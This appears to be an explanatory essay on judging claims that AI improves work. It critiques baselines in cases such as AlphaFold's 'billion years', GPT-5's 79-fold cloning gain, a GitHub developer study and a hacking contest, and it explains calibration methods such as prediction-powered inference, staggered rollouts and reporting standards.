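Her own choices give a rough idea of their value. She was willing to spend 38 minutes on one of these tasks but would not have spent 60, so each was presumably worth between 38 and 60 minutes of work to her. The net benefit is then between 0 and 22 minutes per task, or up to 11 hours for all 30, and the total benefit of the AI is between 15.7 and 26.7 hours. This assumes that she judged the tasks well and was free to refuse them. Her employer might value the old summaries at nothing.

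### A billion years of research

Google DeepMind made a much larger claim of this kind about AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In July 2022, the company expanded its public database to more than 200 million predicted structures. It said that AlphaFold had potentially saved the research world "up to one billion years". According to VentureBeat, the company reasoned that determining one structure by experiment can take a whole PhD and cost an average of $100,000. If a PhD takes five years, determining 200 million structures this way would take a billion years and cost $20 trillion.

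The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that scientists would otherwise have determined all 200 million structures in the laboratory. Fortune (2021) reported that 130 million structures would be 700 times the number in the Protein Data Bank, the archive of experimentally determined structures, so the archive held about 186,000. If AlphaFold had spared scientists as many experiments as they had successfully completed by 2021, at five years each, it would have saved about 930,000 years, less than a thousandth of the claim.

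Another check is to divide by the number of users. Fortune (2025) reports more than 3.3 million users for AlphaFold 2, so a billion years would be about 300 years per user.

Google DeepMind now gives a lower figure of "hundreds of millions of years in research time". In the same sentence, it puts the potential financial saving at "millions of dollars", which would pay for only a few dozen structures at $100,000 each. The word "potentially" makes both claims hard to refute, but a reader could easily take them as estimates of what scientists would really have spent.

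Records of use avoid this problem because they count things that happened. According to Fortune's 2025 article, more than 40,000 academic papers have directly cited the original AlphaFold work, and more than 400 successful patent applications have mentioned the tool. These figures show that scientists found AlphaFold useful, but they do not measure its effect, since some of the papers and patents would have existed without it.

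### Seventy-nine times better than what?

A modelled baseline can also be too low because nobody tried to improve on it. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that its GPT-5 model made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Cloning here means copying a piece of DNA in bacteria, and efficiency means the number of correct copies that scientists recover from a fixed amount of DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, and scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, carried them out. For one of the two steps, they sent the results back so that the model could try again.

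OpenAI compared GPT-5's result with the standard procedure, which the scientists did not try to optimise. GPT-5 had 44 attempts at one step and 13 at the other, and OpenAI does not report giving a human team the same number. If such a team had made the procedure 20 times as efficient, GPT-5's result would have been about four times as good as the team's. Comparing GPT-5 only with the standard procedure shows how much the procedure improved, but not how much of that improvement needed AI.

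Earlier research suggests that people could have achieved some of the 79-fold gain without GPT-5. The gain combines a 2.6-fold improvement in joining the DNA and a 36-fold improvement in getting it into bacteria. OpenAI says that published improvements to the joining step are scarce, but cites one of about 2.5-fold. The two studies used different conditions, so their similar results don't prove that the methods are equally good. The second step provided most of the gain. OpenAI acknowledges that other scientists had reported a conceptually similar approach to that step, but says that GPT-5's version achieved larger gains.

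Choosing the best of many attempts can also exaggerate a gain. In the first round of screening, the scientists measured each variant only once. Suppose that 44 variants all work as well as the standard procedure, but a single measurement is typically off by 30%. The best-looking variant would appear about 65% better by luck. OpenAI dealt with this by retesting the leading candidates, and many did less well the second time. The 79-fold figure comes from three later experiments, so lucky screening results do not explain it.

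The number also does not mean that biologists can work 79 times as fast, because a scientist who already gets enough copies from the standard procedure gains little from more. OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its set-up, and it does not expect the new joining method to compete with the simplicity of the standard one for most purposes.

### More code, but not as much more software

Even with a fair baseline, a claim can exaggerate the benefit by measuring the wrong output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It estimates the effects of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a task. The table shows their combined effect on six measures, from the smallest unit of work to a finished release.

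| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company would report a gain of more than 1,600% if it counted lines of code, 180% if it counted commits, and 30% if it counted releases. Customers can use only what the company releases, so the 30% figure is the closest to what they receive.

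Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when the product is ready. In their model, the output of each stage depends on what arrives from the stage before and on the human effort available. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. If code arriving at a stage increases by a factor A while human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

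[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises for each 1% increase in code. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21% and multiplying it by five raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited supply of code would add less than another percentage point.

Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity to fit the pattern in their data, so it is not independent proof of a bottleneck. AI might also write longer code for the same job, which would raise the number of lines without raising output. But that would not explain their app store results, in which the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the same gap between new releases and downloads or reviews. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to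 discover good ones, and the researchers cannot tell which.

The 30% gain in releases is uncertain too. It comes from the minority of developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI, and it leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, because they cannot release software themselves. The combined figures also add together estimates for different groups of developers, who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and agents in 2025, so nobody observed a 180% rise in commits in any one group.

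This study relies on a modelled baseline. The researchers matched each AI user with a similar developer who was active in the same week one year earlier. To check the method, they applied it to tools without AI. They found no lasting gain from a paid GitHub subscription, but a 23% rise in commits after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker may really help, so they treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. An error of that size would matter little for the estimated 109% effect on commits of agents that work alongside developers, but much more for the same agents' estimated 20% effect on releases. However, the researchers report that the tools without AI had much smaller effects on every measure.

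Demirer and colleagues also compare their modelled estimate of a 36% gain in commits from autocomplete with the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found in randomised experiments, and consider the two consistent. This agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears, because the two figures measure different things. Cui's team counted pull requests, and for pull requests Demirer and colleagues estimate a gain of 11%, less than half the experimental estimate. The experimental estimate is imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference, and the two studies covered different developers.

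### Teams that chose to use AI

In November 2025, the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges. Teams entered either as humans only or as humans supervising AI agents. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* reports that 73.3% of the AI teams that attempted a challenge completed at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. (The counts it gives for the AI teams, 87 out of 120, work out at 72.5%.)

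Hack The Box calls the contest the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind, and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the results in similar terms. The teams faced the same challenges under the same time limit, but neither account mentions random assignment. A team that can connect an AI agent to a hacking platform may already be more skilled or more committed than one that enters out of curiosity, so selection bias could explain some or all of the gap.

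Suppose that AI made no difference, and that 63% of the human-only teams were as capable as the AI teams while the other 37% were beginners who solved nothing. The human-only success rate would then be 0.63 × 73% = 46%, which is the observed rate. Nobody knows how many beginners took part. The comparison could also understate AI's benefit, if the best hackers preferred to compete without AI and weaker ones relied on it.

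Teams that registered but never attempted a challenge do not explain the gap. Among all registered teams, 87 of 156 AI teams (56%) and 441 of 1,337 human-only teams (33%) completed at least one challenge. The ratio of these completion rates is 1.7, slightly higher than among teams that made an attempt.

Hack The Box's method of calculation inflates the report's headline figure, a "3.2x higher solve rate". The company divided the AI teams' success rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. In a contest with two challenges, for example, 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams might solve the first, a ratio of 1.2, while 5% and 1% might solve the second, a ratio of 5. The average ratio would be 3.1, although AI teams would solve only 1.27 times as many challenges on average (32.5% compared with 25.5%). The method gives a challenge that almost nobody solved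 as much weight as one that half the teams solved.

When Hack The Box compared only the top 5% of each group, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.69. The company concludes that AI helps elite teams less. That may be true, but we would also expect the ratio to fall if the full group of human teams included many casual entrants whom the 5% cutoff removed. Selecting the best performers also doesn't make the groups comparable, because the top 5% of 120 AI teams is six teams, which may differ from the best human teams in many ways besides their use of AI.

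### How often does modelling recover the true effect?

Researchers can test a modelled baseline where a randomised trial has already measured the effect. They keep the trial's treatment group, replace its control group with people from another source, and check whether the usual statistical adjustments reproduce the trial's result.

LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, did this with a US programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of work and training. The men included former prisoners, former drug addicts and high-school dropouts, and the women were on welfare. The trial data showed that the programme raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men, according to Imbens and Xu (2024) in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

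LaLonde then replaced the control arm with six comparison groups drawn from two national surveys, some narrowed to people who looked more like the trainees. He used seven statistical models to estimate the effect of the training. Many of the estimates were large and negative, so an analyst without the trial might have concluded that the training reduced people's earnings. Their margins of error were modest, which would have made the wrong estimates look reliable. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the better models. More elaborate models, which tried to account for who joins a training programme, came somewhat closer to the trial's result but still gave a wide range of estimates.

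The comparison groups were different from the trainees. Male trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before the training, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. The survey men were also about nine or ten years older on average and far more likely to have finished high school. The models therefore used data mostly from older men with steady jobs to estimate what young men with low earnings would have earned without the training.

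In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba did better by discarding most of those men. They estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his characteristics would be in the programme, and compared trainees only with survey men who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the trial's result. But they needed two years of past earnings, so they could use only 62% of the male trainees. The trial's own estimate for this smaller group was $1,794, about twice the original figure, so they were not estimating quite the same effect as LaLonde.

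Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with a range of modern methods, which gave similar estimates once they restricted the data to comparable men. Those estimates could still be wrong, because all of the methods assume that no unmeasured difference between the groups affects earnings. To test this assumption, Imbens and Xu used the same approach to estimate the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect must be zero, but the estimates generally were not. An analyst without a trial to check against would therefore have had good reason to distrust a method, even where its main estimate happened to be right. Imbens and Xu conclude that modelling can sometimes reproduce a trial's result, and that researchers now have better ways to judge when it is likely to.

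Online advertising provides a test with far more data. In 2019, Brett Gordon and colleagues published *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, an analysis of 15 randomised experiments on Facebook with about 500 million observations. In each experiment, Facebook randomly withheld an advertiser's adverts from a control group. Gordon's team then ignored the control group and compared people who had seen the adverts with people who could have seen them but had not, adjusting for detailed data on their characteristics and behaviour.

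The adjusted estimates often disagreed with the experiments. Most were too high, some were too low, and in about half of the campaigns they were wrong by a factor of three. Frequent Facebook users see more adverts and may also shop more online, and Facebook chooses who sees an advert partly by predicting who will respond. Even very detailed records did not capture all of the differences between people who saw an advert and people who did not.

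One training programme and 15 advertising campaigns do not give a general success rate for modelling, and both tests were demanding. LaLonde's groups were unusually different, and advertising usually has such a small effect that a slight bias can be larger than the effect itself. The same bias would matter less for an AI tool that doubled someone's output. But people who analyse AI use rarely have as much information about users as Facebook has. Cui and colleagues' modelled estimates for Copilot were too low at one company and too high at another, judged against their own experiments.

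### When a modelled baseline hides a benefit

LaLonde's results show that a poor baseline can make a real benefit look like harm. Estimates of AI's benefits can also be too low. The analyst's 120 hours would have needed different corrections if she had been a beginner who took 120 minutes per task by hand, not the 90 that the company assumed for a professional. With the same checking and failures, the saving on the 70 tasks would have been 70 × (120 − 38) − 10 × 120 = 4,540 minutes, or 75.7 hours. That is almost five times the corrected figure for the experienced analyst.

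Comparing times also ignores differences in quality. Suppose a report takes her 60 minutes without AI and has six errors, while the version she writes with AI takes 38 minutes and has two. The apparent saving is 22 minutes. If she would need another 40 minutes to bring the first report up to the standard of the second, the saving for equal work is 62 minutes. If the AI version is worse, the adjustment reduces the saving.

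Learning can hide a benefit from later measurements. If using the AI teaches the analyst a faster method, a task that used to take her 60 minutes by hand might now take her only 50, still by hand. A company that then measured her without AI would credit the tool with saving 12 minutes instead of 22, because the baseline would include what she learned from the AI. If she instead lost practice and needed 70 minutes, the company would overstate the saving.

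Contamination can hide a benefit in modelled comparisons as well as in trials, which is partly why Demirer and colleagues chose developers from a year earlier for comparison. Their results also show that measuring too soon can miss later gains. Among people who adopted Claude Code, commits were up by about 140% between 11 and 20 weeks after adoption, and by 199% in the following ten weeks. The researchers attribute the further rise mainly to better models, since it coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

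Time saved is an especially poor measure of work that was impossible before. The analyst's extra tasks could be worth at most an hour each because she could have done each one by hand in an hour. That limit doesn't apply to work that someone could not have done at all. Matthew Higgins, a biochemist quoted on Google DeepMind's website, says that AlphaFold took his team's project from basic science to preclinical and clinical development. The company selected the quotation, and one scientist's account can't establish what would have happened without AlphaFold. But if he is right, the benefit is a possible treatment, and counting the years of laboratory work that AlphaFold replaced would miss most of it.

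## How can trials and modelled baselines be used together?

Researchers can measure the error in a modelled baseline by having people do a small random share of the work without AI. They can then use that error to correct the estimate for the rest of the work.

### Correcting a model with a random sample

Suppose a company has 1,100 tasks to do. It picks 100 at random for staff to do without AI, and staff do the other 1,000 with AI. The 100 tasks take an average of 65 minutes each, and the 1,000 take an average of 40. A language model predicts how long each task would take without AI. Its predictions average 92 minutes for the 100 tasks, which is 27 minutes too high, and 90 minutes for the 1,000. Subtracting 27 from 90 gives a corrected baseline of 63 minutes for the 1,000 tasks, and the estimated saving falls from 50 minutes per task (56%) to 23 minutes (37%).

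The company could have used the 65 minutes without correction. The corrected figure is 2 minutes lower because the model's predictions suggest that the sampled tasks happened to be slightly longer than average.

This is a randomised trial with a small control arm, and the predictions help make up for the arm's size. Staff do only 9% of their tasks without AI, which might have been acceptable to some of the programmers who refused to do half their work without it for METR.

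Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula:

corrected mean = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_j) + (1/n) Σ [Y_i − f(X_i)]

The first term is the average prediction, f, over the N tasks that nobody did without AI. The second is the average difference between the real result, Y, and the prediction on the n tasks that people did without AI. If those n tasks are a random sample, the formula gives the right answer on average, however bad the model is. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

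A good model makes the result more precise. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(σ²_error / n + σ²_prediction / N)

where each σ is a standard deviation. Suppose the real times vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the predictions with one of 50, and the prediction errors with one of 30. The margin is then 6.6 minutes, compared with 11.8 for the 100 timed tasks alone. Without the model, the company would have to time about 310 tasks to do as well.

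Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data where they could check the answer. In one test, they asked whether certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in regions without a fixed structure. With AlphaFold's predictions, they needed 316 verified examples to detect the pattern, 60% fewer than the 799 they needed without them. In a study of income and health insurance, predictions reduced the number of examples needed by only 16%, from 6,653 to 5,569. When they treated predictions as real measurements, the resulting confidence interval missed the true value in every test.

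Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the timed tasks alone. Claude's estimates of software task times had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, on a logarithmic scale. If a model's predictions in minutes had the same correlation with the real times, and varied as much, the margin in the example would be 12.8 minutes. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a weight calculated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight here is about 0.42, which reduces the margin to 10.6 minutes. Without a model, the company would have to time 124 tasks to get the same precision, so the 1,000 predictions add as much precision as about 24 more timed tasks.

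The value of predictions also depends on what the model is predicting. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates that a language model's built-in knowledge was worth about 20 real observations for predicting Americans' hourly wages and about 600 for predicting home ownership. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predictions as measurements when planning a study will overestimate its power and collect too little real data.

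### What the correction depends on

The 27-minute correction applies to the other 1,000 tasks only because the company chose the 100 at random. Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long, and the model's errors differ between them.

| | Predicted time without AI | Real time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Long tasks | 120 minutes | 106 minutes | 60 minutes |
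| All tasks | 90 minutes | 63 minutes | 40 minutes |

If staff choose which tasks to do without AI, they might choose only short ones. The company would then find an average error of 40 minutes, reduce its baseline to 50 minutes, and report a saving of 10 minutes instead of 23. If the sample contains some long tasks but too few, the company can give them more weight. This works if the model's errors on the timed tasks are typical of its errors on other tasks of the same length.

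For the same reason, Tamkin and McCrory could not have used their recorded times to correct Claude's estimates for all 100,000 conversations. The recorded times came from software projects, and the conversations covered many other kinds of work.

Even with a random sample, the correction can be right on average but wrong for each type of task. Subtracting 27 minutes from every prediction gives 33 minutes for short tasks and 93 for long ones. AI would then appear to save 13 minutes on short tasks and 33 on long ones, when the true savings are 0 and 46. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes a similar problem in research using language models to label online conversations. The models' errors followed the patterns under study, and correcting for known error rates did not remove them. The paper recommends that people label a sample designed around those patterns. In the example, the company would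 time enough short and long tasks to correct each type separately.

The company must also withhold the 100 task times from the model until the model has made its predictions. If the model sees them as examples first, its errors on those tasks will be smaller than its errors on the rest.

Calibration can't correct for a badly chosen outcome. For the analyst who supposedly saved 120 hours, calibration would have replaced the assumed 90 minutes per task with the 60 she really needed. The company would still have counted tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, and left out the time she spent checking results and redoing failures.

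### Randomising the order of access

A company that won't withhold AI from anyone permanently may still be willing to make some people wait. Suppose it gives AI to one group of offices in February, another in March and the last in April, and chooses the order at random. The table shows how many cases each employee closes per week.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
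| Second group | 20 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| Third group | 20 | 21 | 22 | 25 |

In February, the first group closed two more cases a week than the groups still waiting for AI, and in March the two groups with AI closed two more than the third. Comparing April with January suggests that AI added five cases a week, but three of those must have had another cause, such as a seasonal rise in demand. Real offices would differ from each other far more than these do, so the company would need many of them to see an effect as small as two cases a week.

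The comparison ends in April, when everyone has AI. If the benefit grows with experience, as it seemed to at the company that He and colleagues studied, a rollout over a few months will miss most of it. Staff who know that the tool arrives next month may also put off the work it would help with. Their output would fall in the meantime, making AI look more useful than it is.

Paskov and colleagues suggest studying staggered launches, but companies don't always randomise their order. A launch ordered by geography or server capacity can still be informative if those factors are unrelated to how well people work. Researchers then have to argue that they are unrelated, whereas randomising the order would have ensured it.

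A company can also use a rollout to calibrate staff surveys, which are a cheaper measure. While some offices are waiting, it can ask staff who already have AI how much it has raised their output. If they say 30% and the randomised comparison shows 10%, their estimate is three times the measured gain. Once no control group remains, the company can divide later survey estimates by three, although staff may not keep exaggerating by the same factor.

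### Stored human baselines

Researchers can also avoid asking people to give up AI by using times or scores recorded before AI was common. They give the same tasks to people with a current model and compare the results with this older baseline. The people in the baseline can't have secretly used modern AI, and researchers can reuse their results for every new model.

A comparison between an old group and a new one is still a modelled baseline, because nobody randomly assigned people to the groups. The new participants may be more skilled, or have better software and search tools. The tasks also become outdated. Programmers no longer write by hand some of the simple web components they used to, so a large gain on those tasks would be weak evidence about their current work. A model may also be able to do an old task by itself, in which case the person adds nothing and the study mostly measures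 what the model can do alone.

Old tasks can also leak into the data that developers use to train new models. Suppose 50 stored tasks took an hour each without AI, and people with a new model take an average of 30 minutes, an apparent saving of 50%. If the model learned the answers to ten of them in training and people finish those in 5 minutes each, the other 40 take an average of about 36 minutes. The saving on tasks that the model hadn't seen is about 40%. Researchers can check for leaks by keeping some tasks private and seeing whether the saving is smaller on those.

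Researchers can also update a stored baseline by treating the old times as predictions in the calibration formula. If people took an average of 60 minutes on the full set in 2021, and people today take an average of 10 minutes less than the old times on a random fifth of the tasks, the updated baseline is 50 minutes. People might be faster because their tools have improved. But if today's participants have lost practice at working without AI, they will take longer than they otherwise would, and the update will make AI look more useful.

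### Trials twice a year

The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. Four new frontier models launched while it was running. AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, so they can't run such a trial for each one.

Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, proposed a compromise in his February 2026 account for METR. Companies would continue to assess each new model with benchmarks, sets of test questions that the model answers by itself. Separate teams would run a detailed trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks were misleading. In 2025, the benchmarks would have caused too much alarm, at least about novices in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but Righetti's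 trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome.

Righetti argues that cost is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run the trials. Developing the LAB-Bench questions cost $2.9 million, more than the trial, while the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million. Researchers can reuse a benchmark on later models at little cost, but Righetti notes that models often become too capable for one within months. A trial is harder to repeat because, as one of Paskov's interviewees observed, researchers have to recruit new participants to test another model.

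Most of a trial's costs are fixed, according to Righetti, so letting participants use an additional model is straightforward. But to measure how much each model helped, researchers would need to assign different people to each model, and the 2025 trial had too few people even for two arms.

Periodic trials also provide much weaker calibration than the 100 timed tasks. Each trial gives one comparison between benchmark scores and human performance, so two years of trials would give four. Developers build each new model to be better than the earlier ones, so it can't be treated as a random draw from the same population. A trial that contradicts a benchmark is a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but a few trials can't provide a reliable formula for converting scores into uplift.

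Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can reverse to a meaningful degree. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, the company can strengthen its safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal does not work for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, or for any model that could do unacceptable harm before the next trial, so companies need the evidence before they release those models.

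### What authors should disclose

Readers can judge whether a benchmark, a trial or a combination of the two supports a claim only if the authors publish enough detail. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts. Besides describing any human comparison, it asks developers to report:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what result would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability
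- the number and type of questions, with an example, and how people or models marked the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers tried to get the best performance
- average and best scores, the margin of error and the number of runs
- what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them

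If a detail is too dangerous to publish, developers can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM is only a reporting standard, so a developer could meet all its requirements and still have run a poor test.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines. Under these guidelines, researchers should publish the trial plan in advance, explain every departure from it, describe how they assigned people, and report how many people they excluded and why. They should also report possible harms in both arms, such as lost skills or overreliance on AI, and share their data, code and prompts where they can. They should disclose who funded the trial, who controlled its design and publication, and whether an AI company provided free access to the model being tested.

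The paper argues that claims should be stronger only where outsiders have checked more of the work. It cites evidence that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects are typically less than half their original size. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves trials of AI, and the paper acknowledges that some research teams may find them hard to meet.

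### Checking a claimed gain

A reader can ask five questions about any claim that AI improved someone's work:

- Comparison: what tools and help did people without the AI have, or who or what estimated their performance?
- Assignment: did chance decide who or which tasks got the AI, or did people choose?
- Outcome: did the study measure something that matters in itself, such as finished work of equal quality, and did it count the time spent on checking and corrections?
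- Uncertainty: how wide is the margin of error, how many people is it based on, and did the researchers choose this result before seeing the data?
- Date and model: which version of the AI did people use, when, and how much practice did they have with it?
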